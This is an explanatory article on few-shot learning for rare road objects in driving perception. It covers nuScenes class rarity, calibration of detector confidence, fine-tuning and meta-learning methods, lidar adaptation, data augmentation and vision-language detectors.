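# Few-shot learning for rare objects in driving perception, and the reliability of its confidence on unfamiliar inputs

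## What are rare road objects, few-shot learning and calibrated confidence?

An automated vehicle needs a constantly updated list of the objects around it, such as cars, people and traffic cones, and where each is heading. A neural network called an object detector produces this list from the data supplied by cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points). The detector learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, typically thousands for each kind of object. Driving data contains that many cars and pedestrians, but not that many ambulances, wheelchairs or strollers. Few-shot learning methods teach a detector a new kind of object from a handful of labelled examples, often between one and ten.

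Detectors also give every object they report a confidence score from 0 to 1, which the rest of the vehicle's software acts on. A detector may find a stroller but score it far too low, or mistake a shopping cart for a stroller with near certainty. For rare objects, we therefore need to know both whether the detector finds them and whether its scores are reliable.

### How rare the objects are

Much of the research uses nuScenes, a public dataset that nuTonomy (now Motional) recorded in Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.5 hours in total (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Annotators labeled two frames per second of driving, drawing a 3D box around each object that belonged to one of 23 classes and had at least one lidar or radar point on it.

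In *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) counted the physical objects in the dataset's training and validation parts, which hold 850 of the 1,000 scenes according to the split in *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). A data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists the number of labelled boxes, which is much larger because the same car gets a new box in every labelled frame.

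| Class | Objects | Of these, in the validation part | Labelled boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27,701 | 4,543 | 493,322 |
| Stroller | 63 | 8 | 1,072 |
| Police vehicle | 26 | 2 | 638 |
| Wheelchair | 18 | 0 | 503 |
| Ambulance | 2 | 1 | 49 |

The dataset contains more than a thousand cars for every police vehicle. Liu and colleagues estimate that collecting as many police vehicles as cars might take 15,000 hours of driving, a thousand times the 15 hours they assume the dataset covers. That estimate is loose because Caesar and colleagues picked the labelled 5.5 hours by hand from 15 hours of driving, partly to include rare classes such as ambulances and animals. Ordinary driving would presumably include fewer police vehicles per hour than the chosen scenes, but we can't tell from the dataset how many fewer.

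The validation column matters too, because researchers test a detector on objects it did not train on. The validation part has no wheelchairs, so researchers cannot use it to measure how well a detector recognizes them. Liu and colleagues left out wheelchairs and ambulances for this reason. For police vehicles and strollers, they moved some objects from the training part to the validation part to have enough to test on.

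The official nuScenes benchmark avoids the problem by leaving these classes out. It scores detectors on ten classes, and the supplement to the *nuScenes* conference paper (2020) assigns police vehicles, ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs to "void". An ordinary detector learns to treat everything outside its class list as background and suppress it (Köhler, Eisenbach and Gross, *Few-Shot Object Detection*, 2024). A detector trained only for the benchmark therefore learns, to some extent, to ignore strollers.

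### What a detector puts out

For each object, a 3D detector reports a box (position, size, heading, and often velocity), a class from its fixed list, and a confidence score. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes these boxes as the input for tracking and collision avoidance. Tracking links an object's boxes from successive moments under one identity. Planning then chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

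The raw output contains many boxes with very low scores, most of them wrong, so the system usually drops every box that scores below a set threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer false detections for the vehicle to react to, but it also discards more real objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) notes that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, whereas a miss may cause a collision and leaves no trace while the vehicle is running. In one image from *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), YOLOv5, a widely used camera detector, missed the pedestrians on the right at a threshold of 80% but found them at 50%. Elsewhere in the same comparison, a pedestrian who did not exist received a score of 89%, high enough to pass even the 80% threshold.

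Missing an object in one frame rarely matters, because the tracker keeps objects detected in earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops an object after 9 missed detections in a row and 5 further misses lead to a crash. An object that scores just under the detection threshold in every frame is therefore much more dangerous than one whose score moves above and below it.

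*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors attach confidence to the objects they report but not to the areas where they report nothing. Yet a planner mostly needs to determine whether the stretch of road it is about to use is free.

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported objects that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a test set contains 20 strollers and the detector reports 10, of which 8 are right, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall across all thresholds gives a curve, and AP is the area under it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP.

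Many benchmarks count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by a certain amount. nuScenes instead requires the two centres to lie close together on the ground, and averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that this separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, for which sparse lidar often gives too little information. Caesar and colleagues also had small objects in mind, because a pedestrian's box that is slightly off may not overlap the true box at all. They also discard the part of the precision-recall curve where either value is below 10%, and give a class an AP of zero if nothing is left, which can easily happen to a rare class.

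Taylor and colleagues object that AP averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how a detector performs at the one a vehicle would actually use. AP also depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, AP would stay the same, but a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 would drop practically every object. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure closer to what a vehicle needs, which compares the plan a planner makes from the detector's output with the plan it makes from human labels.

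### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all detections with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct, meaning the right class in roughly the right place. The detector is overconfident if only 60% are correct, and underconfident if 95% are. Engineers often use post-hoc calibration, which means fitting a correction to the scores after training, using held-out labelled data.

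Calibration is a property of a group of detections, and with rare objects the choice of group makes a large difference. Suppose that 1,000 detections have a score of 0.8, with 990 labelled "car" and 10 labelled "police vehicle", and that 796 of the car labels and 4 of the police vehicle labels are correct. The group as a whole is perfectly calibrated, since 800 of the 1,000 labels are correct, but only 40% of the police vehicle labels are. The usual formulas average the gap between score and precision over many detections, so this error doesn't show in the result unless someone computes them separately for each class, as Beemelmanns and colleagues do on nuScenes.

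Why should a planner care? A rule that Taylor and colleagues propose makes the answer concrete. Let λ be the number of false alarms that one would accept in order to avoid one missed object. Take a box that is real with probability p. Keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp in the same currency. Keeping is the cheaper choice whenever

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 4, the system should keep every box whose probability p of being real is at least 20%. Part of the evaluation of this rule is only planned so far. The arithmetic holds for any true probability, but if p is a miscalibrated score, the rule can keep or discard the wrong boxes.

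If the detector is overconfident, perhaps only 5 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.3 are real. The rule keeps them all, which causes 95 false alarms. Dropping them would have caused only 5 misses, which are as bad as 20 false alarms. If the detector is underconfident, perhaps 50 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.1 are real. The rule drops them all, which avoids 50 false alarms but causes 50 misses, which are as bad as 200 false alarms. If the detector is overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others, moving the threshold to correct one error makes the other worse.

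Overconfidence can also do harm when the object is real but misclassified. If a detector reports a stroller as a traffic cone with a score of 0.95, the planner can reasonably treat it as an object that will stay still. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) describes how underconfidence can arise from training. Detection transformers, a common type of detector, produce several predictions for the same object, and training pushes the scores of all but one towards zero. A low score for "person" therefore does not show on its own whether the prediction is for something ambiguous, such as a person on a billboard, or is a secondary prediction for a pedestrian who is plainly there.

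### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

Engineers call many situations in which perception struggles "corner cases". *VLM-C4L* (2025) uses the term for rare and unexpected scenarios, including unusual objects, conditions and behaviours. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they conflict. An early one requires an unpredictable object in a relevant location. Later ones sort cases by level, from faulty pixels up to whole traffic scenarios. One of these counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that take over from the driver under limited conditions work only in traffic jams.

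Schmidt and colleagues propose to define a corner case by the training data instead: it is any input that has almost zero probability under the data the model learned from. They then distinguish new objects in an otherwise ordinary scene ("semantic") from changes to the whole input, such as fog ("co-variate"). This is a real improvement, because it replaces a human's sense of what is odd with something that one can in principle check. For questions about confidence it is still too coarse, since "semantic" covers both an object of an unknown class and an odd-looking object of a known one. It helps to keep four kinds apart:

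- A new class: a stroller in front of a detector that knows only the ten benchmark classes of nuScenes. No class on its list is correct, so any answer it gives is wrong, and a high score makes it worse.
- An unusual member of a known class: a construction vehicle of a shape that the training data lacks. Fong and colleagues found construction vehicles to be the most irregular in size when they checked the nuScenes labels. Here a correct answer exists, and a calibrated detector should give it with a lower score if it errs more often on such vehicles.
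- An unfamiliar configuration, meaning known objects in a pose, combination or arrangement that is absent from the training data: a pickup towed backwards, say. The detector may know trucks very well and still get the heading or the motion wrong.
- New conditions, that is, another place, other weather or another sensor: a detector that trained on clear days enters fog. Every object in view changes at once, including the common ones.

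The borders are not sharp. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a known object in an unusual place behaves like an unknown object if the model's output depends on location, and is not a corner case otherwise. Their definition also implies that fog stops being a corner case once the training data contains fog. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on the training data as well as the input, so two companies with different data will have different lists of unfamiliar objects. A situation can also be dangerous without being unfamiliar. For example, a detector may have trained on hundreds of pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars.

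Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Papers most often use the term for new conditions, but it covers all four kinds.

### Few-shot learning and its neighbours

Few-shot learning mainly addresses the new class. In the standard set-up, which Köhler and colleagues describe, the training data has two parts whose classes do not overlap. One part has abundant labels for common classes. The other has exactly K labelled objects for each of N further classes, so the task is called N-way K-shot detection. In a 4-way 10-shot task, for example, the detector learns four rare classes from ten labelled objects each, or 40 in total.

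A detector trained only on these 40 objects memorises them and does badly on other members of the same classes. Training on all the classes together biases the detector heavily towards the common ones, because they make up nearly all the examples. Few-shot methods are designed to avoid both problems, usually by training on the common classes first and then adapting to the rare ones.

A "shot" is one labelled example, but what counts as one example varies. In image detection, it is one labelled object in one picture. Liu and colleagues, who work with lidar, count all the frames in which an object appears as one shot, since each frame may contain only a few points from it. The 26 police vehicles in nuScenes have 638 labelled boxes, about 25 each, so ten shots by this definition are roughly 250 boxes. 10-shot results on lidar are therefore hard to compare with 10-shot results on photographs.

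Three related tasks are easy to confuse with few-shot learning. In zero-shot recognition (K = 0), the detector gets no labelled examples of a class and has to rely on the meaning of the class name. Köhler and colleagues note that this works for everyday objects that are easy to name, but less well when a precise name is hard to find or two objects look much alike. Long-tailed training uses all the available labels, thousands for some classes and dozens for others, in a single training run and tries to keep the large classes from dominating the small ones. Out-of-distribution detection only flags that an input does not belong to the data, or to any of the classes, that the model knows, without trying to name the object. A vehicle might use it to slow down for something it cannot identify.

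Papers on few-shot detection and papers on tuning CLIP use "base" and "novel" differently. Few-shot detection papers call the common classes "base" and the classes with few examples "novel". CLIP is a vision-language model, pretrained on paired images and text, and users can ask it for a class by name. Papers on tuning it call the classes with a few labelled examples "base" and those with none "new" or "novel". A figure for "novel classes" can therefore describe objects with ten labelled examples in one paper and none in another. The terms in the left-hand column below avoid this ambiguity.

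| Term | Labelled examples | In few-shot detection papers | In papers on tuning CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | Many | "base" | no fixed counterpart |
| Few-shot class | K per class | "novel" | "base" |
| Unseen class | None | the zero-shot case | "new" or "novel" |

An ambulance can belong in any of the three rows, depending on how many labelled ambulances a particular team had.

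## How does a detector learn a road object from a few labelled examples?

Suppose an engineer has a detector that recognises cars, trucks and pedestrians, plus ten labelled examples of strollers. If the engineer keeps training the detector on only the strollers, it memorises those ten examples and usually gets worse at recognising cars, trucks and pedestrians. Researchers call this loss of accuracy on the common classes catastrophic forgetting. Most few-shot methods limit the damage in one of two ways. Fine-tuning methods retrain only a small part of the detector, while meta-learning methods train it on many simulated few-shot tasks before the real one.

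### Two-stage fine-tuning

Much of the work on camera images builds on the Faster R-CNN detector. Its largest part, the feature extractor, turns a picture into a grid of numbers (features) that record edges, textures and parts of objects. Another part proposes areas that probably contain an object. For each area, a classifier picks a class and a box regressor refines the position and size of the box around the object. Much of what the feature extractor learns, such as how to detect wheels, is also useful for classes that were not in its training data.

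Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Few-Shot Object Detection*, built their two-stage fine-tuning approach (TFA) on this division:

1. Train the whole detector on the common classes, with all the labels available.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, so that its weights no longer change, and add outputs for the few-shot classes to the classifier and the box regressor.
3. Retrain only the classifier and the box regressor, on a small set with K examples of every class. The set includes the common classes, so that the classifier keeps practising them.

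Freezing the feature extractor helps because training on a few examples can easily distort it. According to *When Few-Shot Learning Meets Video Object Detection* (2021), retraining the whole detector together usually overfits, and researchers mostly use it as a weak baseline.

TFA also changes how the classifier computes its scores. An ordinary classifier multiplies the features x of an area with a weight vector w for each class and adds up the results, so long vectors give high scores whatever their direction. TFA instead uses the cosine similarity, which ignores length:

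s = α · (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The K examples of a class therefore only need to determine the direction of its weight vector. Wang and colleagues found that this reduces the variation within each class. It improved accuracy on few-shot classes, with a smaller drop in accuracy on common classes than with an ordinary classifier, especially when there were few examples.

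The scaling factor α also affects the confidence scores. The classifier uses the softmax function to turn its similarities into scores that add up to 1. With 14 classes plus background and α = 1, no score can exceed about 0.35, even if the features match one class perfectly and point directly away from all the others. With α = 20, a lead of 0.2 in cosine similarity over each of the others gives a score of 0.80. The same evidence can produce a low or a high score depending on a constant that an engineer picked, so a high score doesn't show that ten examples were enough.

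### Meta-learning

Meta-learning splits training into many short episodes that imitate the task the detector will face later. Each episode uses a few classes, with K labelled examples of each (the support set) and more pictures of the same classes (the query set). The detector uses the support set to find the objects in the query pictures, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on them. The episodes contain only common classes at first, then include the few-shot classes too in a second stage.

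An extra network turns the support pictures of a class into a vector with one number per feature channel. Each channel responds to a particular kind of pattern. The detector multiplies the features of the query picture by this vector, channel by channel. For strollers, the vector might strengthen channels that respond to small wheels and thin frames and weaken those that respond to windscreens. The detector then uses the reweighted features to detect strollers.

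Several detectors use the labelled examples to reweight the features of a new image. Meta-Reweight does this for the whole image, while Meta-RCNN does it for each proposed region. Add-Info also passes the difference between the query features and the support features to the final layers, which gives them a direct measure of how far a candidate departs from the examples.

### An early test on Indian roads

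Researchers had mostly developed these methods on everyday photographs. In *Few-Shot Learning for Road Object Detection*, Majee, Agrawal and Subramanian (2021) at Intel tested four of them on the India Driving Dataset, a set of labelled street images, using ten labelled examples per class in every test. They believed they were the first to test few-shot detection on real driving scenes.

In their "same-domain" split, Majee and colleagues took ten ordinary classes and treated three of them (bicycles, buses and trucks) as if they were rare. Their "open-set" split is closer to the real problem. They took the dataset's catch-all class for vehicles that fit nowhere else and sorted its larger objects by hand into 221 street carts, 89 tractors, 43 excavators, 42 water tankers and 20 cranes. They dropped the cranes, which never appeared on the drivable part of the road, and used the other four as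 few-shot classes alongside ten common ones.

The table shows mAP50, which counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Method | Few-shot classes, same-domain | Common classes, same-domain | Few-shot classes, open-set | Common classes, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFA | 22.1 | 31.2 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
| Meta-Reweight | 10.9 | 26.4 | not run | not run |
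| Add-Info | 7.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Meta-RCNN | 4.2 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 27.9 |

On the same-domain split, TFA scored twice as high on the few-shot classes as the best meta-learning method. Part of the gap may come from the underlying detectors, because Meta-Reweight builds on a YOLO-type detector and TFA on Faster R-CNN. With full training data, YOLOv3 scored 26.7 in the study and Faster R-CNN scored 45.4. The meta-learning methods may also have done worse because they had only seven common classes to train on. Majee and colleagues suspect that the new classes look too much alike for these methods to separate them.

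The near tie on the open-set split is uncertain because at least one of Add-Info's three reported mAP scores must be wrong. Its score over all classes is 32.0, but an average can't be lower than both its parts, which are 33.0 on common classes and 36.0 on few-shot classes. TFA's advantage on the common classes is much larger. Its 47.4 slightly exceeds the 45.4 that Faster R-CNN reached on the same ten classes with ordinary training, so learning the few-shot classes apparently didn't reduce TFA's accuracy on the common ones.

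TFA did better on tractors and excavators than on buses and trucks, probably because Majee and colleagues only counted rare vehicles larger than 100 by 100 pixels. Vehicles that appear large in the image are easier to detect than distant ones.

Many of the remaining errors were mix-ups between classes. TFA often confused trucks with cars, bicycles with motorcycles, and water tankers with cars, in up to 40% of cases for the worst pair. Agarwal (2022), in *Attention Guided Cosine Margin To Overcome Class Imbalance*, found that the features of common and few-shot classes overlap considerably in several few-shot detectors. If a water tanker and a truck have nearly the same features, the classifier can't easily tell them apart when the feature extractor is frozen.

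### Adding a class to a lidar detector

Lidar makes this overlap worse, because a point cloud records shape but no colour or texture. A police car has roughly the same shape as any other car. *FOMO-3D* (2026), which covers long-tailed 3D detection on nuScenes, shows a scene in which a lidar-only detector labels an emergency vehicle as a car. A camera model pretrained on images and text labels it correctly, but the combined system loses the correct label.

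Liu and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning idea to lidar. They started from CenterPoint, a detector that divides the space around the vehicle into small cells, computes features for them and flattens the result into a map seen from above. Several output branches take this map as input. For each class, a branch produces a heatmap that scores every position as a possible centre of an object of that class. The branch also predicts the object's size, heading and velocity.

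In one study, researchers trained CenterPoint on the ten benchmark classes, then added a small branch for each of four few-shot classes: police vehicles, strollers, bicycle racks, and things that people push or pull, such as shopping carts. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the new branches, using ten labelled examples per class.

Liu and colleagues kept the labels of all common objects and limited only the few-shot classes to ten objects each, whereas TFA retrains the outputs for all classes on a balanced set. They did this because a lidar scene can contain hundreds of objects. If only the few sampled objects had labels, the detector would treat all the other cars in the scene as background and learn to suppress the same kind of object it has to find in other scenes.

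Each shot covers all the frames in which an object appears, because a single frame records only the side facing the sensor, from one distance. As the vehicle drives past, the points land on different parts of the object, so the frames together show its shape much better. However, more frames of the same ten strollers don't show the detector how other strollers differ from them.

Training the new branches runs into a severe imbalance. Almost every position on a stroller heatmap is background, and the first stage of training has taught the network to treat strollers as background as well. Liu and colleagues address this with what they call a sample adaptive balance loss. A loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and theirs adds up the following term over the positions on the heatmap:

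−w · [y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

Here f is the predicted score, and y is 1 where there really is an object of the class and 0 elsewhere. The weight w depends on the position:

- Where there is an object, w = √(1 − f), so objects that already score highly count less.
- Where there is background with a score of at most 0.1, w = P / (P + N), with P the number of object positions and N the number of background positions.
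- Where there is background with a score above 0.1, w = H / (H + P), with H the number of such false responses.

In a heatmap with 10,000 positions, one stroller and 20 false responses, each ordinary background position gets a weight of 1/10,000, so all of them together count about as much as the one stroller. Each false response gets a weight of 20/21, or about 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the stroller and the things the branch mistakes for one.

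This weighting could also distort the confidence scores. Suppose 1% of positions with a certain appearance contain a stroller. While their score is below 0.1, the background cases have almost no weight, so the occasional stroller pushes the score up. Above 0.1, the background cases have about 10,000 times as much weight and push it down again. The score would tend to settle near 0.1, ten times the true share. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

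### What the detector forgets

Liu and colleagues also retrained larger parts of the network, and their results show how much forgetting lowers accuracy. The table gives the mAP on nuScenes with ten labelled examples per class. The "shared layer" is the last layer before the branches.

| Parts retrained | Common classes | Few-shot classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (before adaptation) | 73.3 | – |
| Whole network | 51.4 | 12.8 |
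| Everything except the old branches | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Shared layer and all branches | 65.9 | 5.4 |
| All branches | 66.5 | 5.0 |
| New branches only | 70.8 | 5.9 |
| New branches only, with the balance loss | 70.8 | 6.7 |

Retraining the whole network gave the best result on the few-shot classes. Compared with the frozen version, though, it gained only about 6 points on four rare classes and lost about 19 on ten common ones. Few engineers would accept that trade-off on a public road, where cars and pedestrians are in view nearly all the time. Liu and colleagues treat a score of 12.8 as roughly the most CenterPoint can achieve with such data, and the frozen version reaches about half that.

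The worst result for common classes came from freezing the old branches while retraining everything before them, because those branches then received different features from the ones they were trained on.

The common classes lost 2.5 points even though only the new branches changed. Liu and colleagues explain that the detector used to assign objects with few laser points to one of the common classes, but can now assign them to the few-shot classes instead.

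Giving each few-shot class its own branch improved detection more than the new loss did. When Liu and colleagues put the new classes into existing branches with similar objects, such as police vehicles with trucks, the few-shot mAP was 2.1, compared with 5.9 for separate branches. Adding the loss raised it to 6.7 with a cut-off of 0.1 for false responses. With cut-offs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the few-shot mAP was 5.4, 6.2, 5.0 and 5.3. Three of these are worse than the result without the loss, and there is no consistent trend as the cut-off rises, so the improvement of 0.8 could be mostly chance.

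An mAP of 6.7, read as the plain area under the precision-recall curve, could describe a detector that finds 13 of every 100 objects and is wrong in half of its reports. nuScenes trims the curve, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. Imprecise boxes don't explain most of the low score, because the few-shot classes reach only 9.5 even when boxes up to 4 metres off count as correct.

### Making more examples by copy and paste

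Engineers can produce more examples instead of changing how the detector learns from ten. Copy-paste augmentation cuts labelled objects out of some scenes and inserts them into others. Liu and colleagues did this with lidar points whenever a training scene contained fewer than two objects of a few-shot class.

*Traffic Context Aware Data Augmentation for Rare Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) studied where and how to paste rare objects into camera images, mainly using traffic cones. The method first finds the free road surface, the lanes and the other road users in a background picture, so that cones land on the ground, usually along a lane. It then calculates each cone's position and size from the camera geometry. For a camera at height h with focal length f (in pixels), a point on flat ground at distance d appears f · h / d pixels below the horizon,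 and an object of real height r is f · r / d pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the base of a 0.7-metre cone at 20 metres is 75 pixels below the horizon, and the cone is 35 pixels tall. Finally, the method adjusts the cone's colours to match the surroundings and smooths its edges.

They trained YOLOv5 on such pictures and tested it on real ones. Pasting cones at random gave an AP of 14.7, and the full method gave 21.4. Restricting the cones to free road surface did not help by itself (13.8). Also giving them the right size produced the largest gain (17.9), and colour and blending added smaller ones. The detector found 34% of the cones, up from 22%. It also showed mild forgetting, as mAP on the common classes was 58.1 when it was trained without cones and 55.5 when it was trained with the full method.

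Pasted examples worked best as a supplement to real ones. In a smaller experiment, training on real cones gave an AP of 19.2, training on pasted cones gave 18.6, and training on both gave 28.1. The pasted pictures used only 90 cut-out cones, and increasing the number of cut-outs from 100 to 900 brought no improvement. This is encouraging for cones, which look much alike, but it may not hold for strollers or wheelchairs, which vary more and appear with people. The pasting rules also assume where objects belong. A detector trained on cones standing along lanes has not been trained on cones lying on their sides or carried on the back of a truck.

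More recent work generates whole driving videos instead of pasting objects. *M4World* (2026) describes a model that produces videos from several cameras at once and can place an object in a given 3D box. Many rare objects appeared in fewer than five training clips, and ordinary training did not reliably teach the model to draw them. In a method much like TFA, the model then trains for a few hundred steps on each rare object, using an even mix of rare and ordinary clips and updating only a small share of its weights. Retraining all the weights can make the videos less varied and weaken control over the scene, which is a form of catastrophic forgetting.

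### Another place and another sensor

Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, recorded with the same sensor in the same two cities. A company that moves into a new city may face new objects, unfamiliar streets and a different lidar at once. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) test this situation in *From Dataset to Real-world*. They train a detector on one public dataset and adapt it to another with five labelled objects per class, including the common classes. The sensors differ a lot. By their count, the lidar of the German KITTI dataset has 64 beams and that of the Audi dataset A2D2 only 16, so A2D2's point clouds are far sparser.

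Their method uses parts of both families. Before adaptation, the detector trains on simulated few-shot tasks, as in meta-learning, to find starting weights from which it can adapt quickly. During adaptation, it learns a typical feature vector (a prototype) for each class. Training moves each prototype closer, in cosine similarity, to the features of its class's five examples and further from those of the other classes. The detector then uses the prototypes to adjust the features of each candidate object before classifying it.

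The method also uses camera images. Image models, pretrained on large collections of pictures and text, outline objects by class name, and the laser points inside each outline show roughly where the object is. The method then fits a 3D box to these points, using the average size of the five examples and searching for the best position and heading. The laser mostly hits the near sides of cars and buses, so for these objects the search pulls the near sides of the box towards the points. For pedestrians and bicycles, it places the centre of the box near the centre of the points.

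The table shows the mAP on the few-shot classes, averaged over five runs. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means continuing to train on the five examples per class.

| Trained on → adapted to | Ordinary fine-tuning | Frozen network with new branches (Liu and colleagues) | Li, Shen and colleagues | Ordinary training on all target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → KITTI | 5.5 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 12.5 | 1.3 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
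| KITTI → A2D2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| KITTI → Argoverse 2 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 18.5 |

The frozen network does worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every row. Retraining the whole network also gave better few-shot results within nuScenes, but only about twice as good (12.8 against 6.7), whereas here the gap is at least threefold. Li, Shen and colleagues attribute the frozen network's poor results on new classes to having no mechanism for transferring knowledge from common classes. Freezing probably also hurts because the feature extractor can't adapt to the new sensor. On the common classes, freezing had helped within nuScenes, but here it clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning only on the move to Argoverse 2 (6.1 against 3.2). Freezing preserves what the detector has already learned, which helps only if that still applies to the new data.

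Most of the improvement in the fourth column comes from the camera images. In the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, adding only the prototypes to ordinary fine-tuning raised the few-shot mAP from 5.5 to 8.1, while adding only the image component raised it to 11.2. With PV-RCNN++ as the underlying detector instead, the few-shot results on the first three tasks changed little, to 11.1, 16.0 and 5.8, according to the preprint.

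The same study also varied the number of examples, again from nuScenes to KITTI.

| Shots per class | Common classes | Few-shot classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 32.1 | 21.6 |
| All target data, ordinary training | 41.3 | 18.4 |

Without any adaptation, the detector scored 14.2 on the common classes. Adapting it with one or three examples per class made it worse at detecting cars, pedestrians and trucks. On the easier transfer from Waymo to KITTI, even five examples slightly lowered the score on the common classes, from 26.9 to 25.4. With 40 examples, the adapted detector scored higher on the few-shot classes than one trained in the ordinary way on all the data. The ordinary detector's score isn't an upper limit, however, because its training suffers from class imbalance and it lacks the image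 component.

The few-shot classes in these tests, which include vans, trams, cyclists, buses and traffic cones, are new to the detector but not especially rare. Results for rarer objects, such as strollers or police vehicles, could be worse.

### Where accuracy stands

With five to ten examples per class, these lidar detectors reach an mAP of roughly 2 to 18 on the new classes. The 6.7 on nuScenes falls in that range, but the numbers aren't exactly comparable because nuScenes measures the distance between centres and the KITTI-style tests use a different rule. Camera detectors do better. *FSDAM* (2025), a study of where drivers look, cites 15 to 30 AP with 10 to 30 examples for few-shot detection in general, and says that few-shot learning "remains underexplored" in autonomous driving.

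The basic method is still in use five years after TFA. *A novel few-shot object detection framework for multi-scene driving* (Dong, Xiao and Wei, 2025) uses a cosine classifier to reduce the variation within each class. The larger recent gains, as in the cross-domain tests, came from image models already trained on many objects from other data.

All these methods also need somebody to find the K examples first. *SearchAD* (2026) tests this step on 423,000 frames from 11 driving datasets, in which annotators marked objects from 90 rare categories, some appearing fewer than 50 times. Search models must retrieve the frames that match a written description or an example picture. Fine-tuning the models on such data helped considerably, but *SearchAD* still describes their overall performance as "unsatisfactory". A team that wants ten labelled wheelchairs may have to look through a lot of footage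 by hand before it can train a detector.

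## How much do pretrained vision-language models help with rare road objects?

An engineer who can't find ten labelled images of wheelchairs could instead type the word "wheelchair" and use a pretrained vision-language model to detect them. These models have trained on millions of captioned pictures from the web, some of which presumably show wheelchairs. Researchers call detectors built on these models open-vocabulary because they have no fixed class list, and the user supplies the class names when running them.

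### How the detector compares a box with a word

Grounding DINO, a widely used detector of this type, takes a picture and a text prompt such as "car, stroller, wheelchair". One network turns the picture into features, and another turns each word into a vector. Further layers mix the two, so the image features already depend on the prompt before the detector settles on any boxes. Each candidate box ends up with a vector q, which the detector compares with the vector t of each word:

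s = 1 / (1 + e^(−q · t))

Training raises the product q · t for matching boxes and words and lowers it for all other pairs. The formula converts the product into a score between 0 and 1. A product of 0 gives 0.5, and a product of −1.2 gives 0.23.

TFA has to learn the direction of the vector for "stroller" from K labelled strollers, whereas here the text network supplies that vector without any examples from the road. This works only to the extent that pretraining has linked the word to the object's appearance. In one street image from *SearchAD*, the prompt "Rollator" gave the rollator (a wheeled walking frame) a score below 0.23 and the car in front a score of 0.43. The prompt that worked best for this class was a full sentence about a person walking with their rollator.

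### Why the classic few-shot test lost its point

*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) compared few-shot detectors with Grounding DINO, a pretrained vision-language model, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The classic protocol treats 60 of COCO's classes as common and the other 20 as few-shot, here with 30 examples each. The best few-shot detector reached an average precision (AP) of 33.1 over all classes, while Grounding DINO, which had never trained on COCO, reached 48.3. On the 20 few-shot classes alone, the few-shot detector reached 14.2 and Grounding DINO 54.3.

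The comparison is uneven because researchers deliberately removed the 20 classes from the few-shot detectors' training data, while Grounding DINO trained on other large collections of labelled and captioned pictures that very likely contain all of them. The 20 classes include cars and people, and Grounding DINO did even better on them than on the 60 common classes (46.3), so they are rare only by the rules of the test. Even before vision-language models, most few-shot detectors had already seen some of these classes, because they start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that includes cats and sports cars.

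Madan and colleagues conclude that a few-shot test should allow any pretraining and use harder classes. If an object is common on the web, an engineer has little reason to start from a detector that was never trained on it. However, we can't infer much from the COCO result about detecting wheelchairs in traffic.

### When the word means something else

A model that recognises trucks well can still use a different definition of "truck" from a driving dataset's. In *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception*, Peri (2026) notes that "truck" mostly means a pickup on the web but may mean a semi-truck in a driving dataset. In nuImages, the camera-image companion of nuScenes, annotators draw one box around the cab and label the trailer as a separate object, while a pretrained detector draws one box around the whole vehicle. Annotators also include the rider in a bicycle's box, but the detector does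 not. If the bicycle fills only the lower half of the labelled box, the two boxes overlap by at most 50%, regardless of the detector's confidence.

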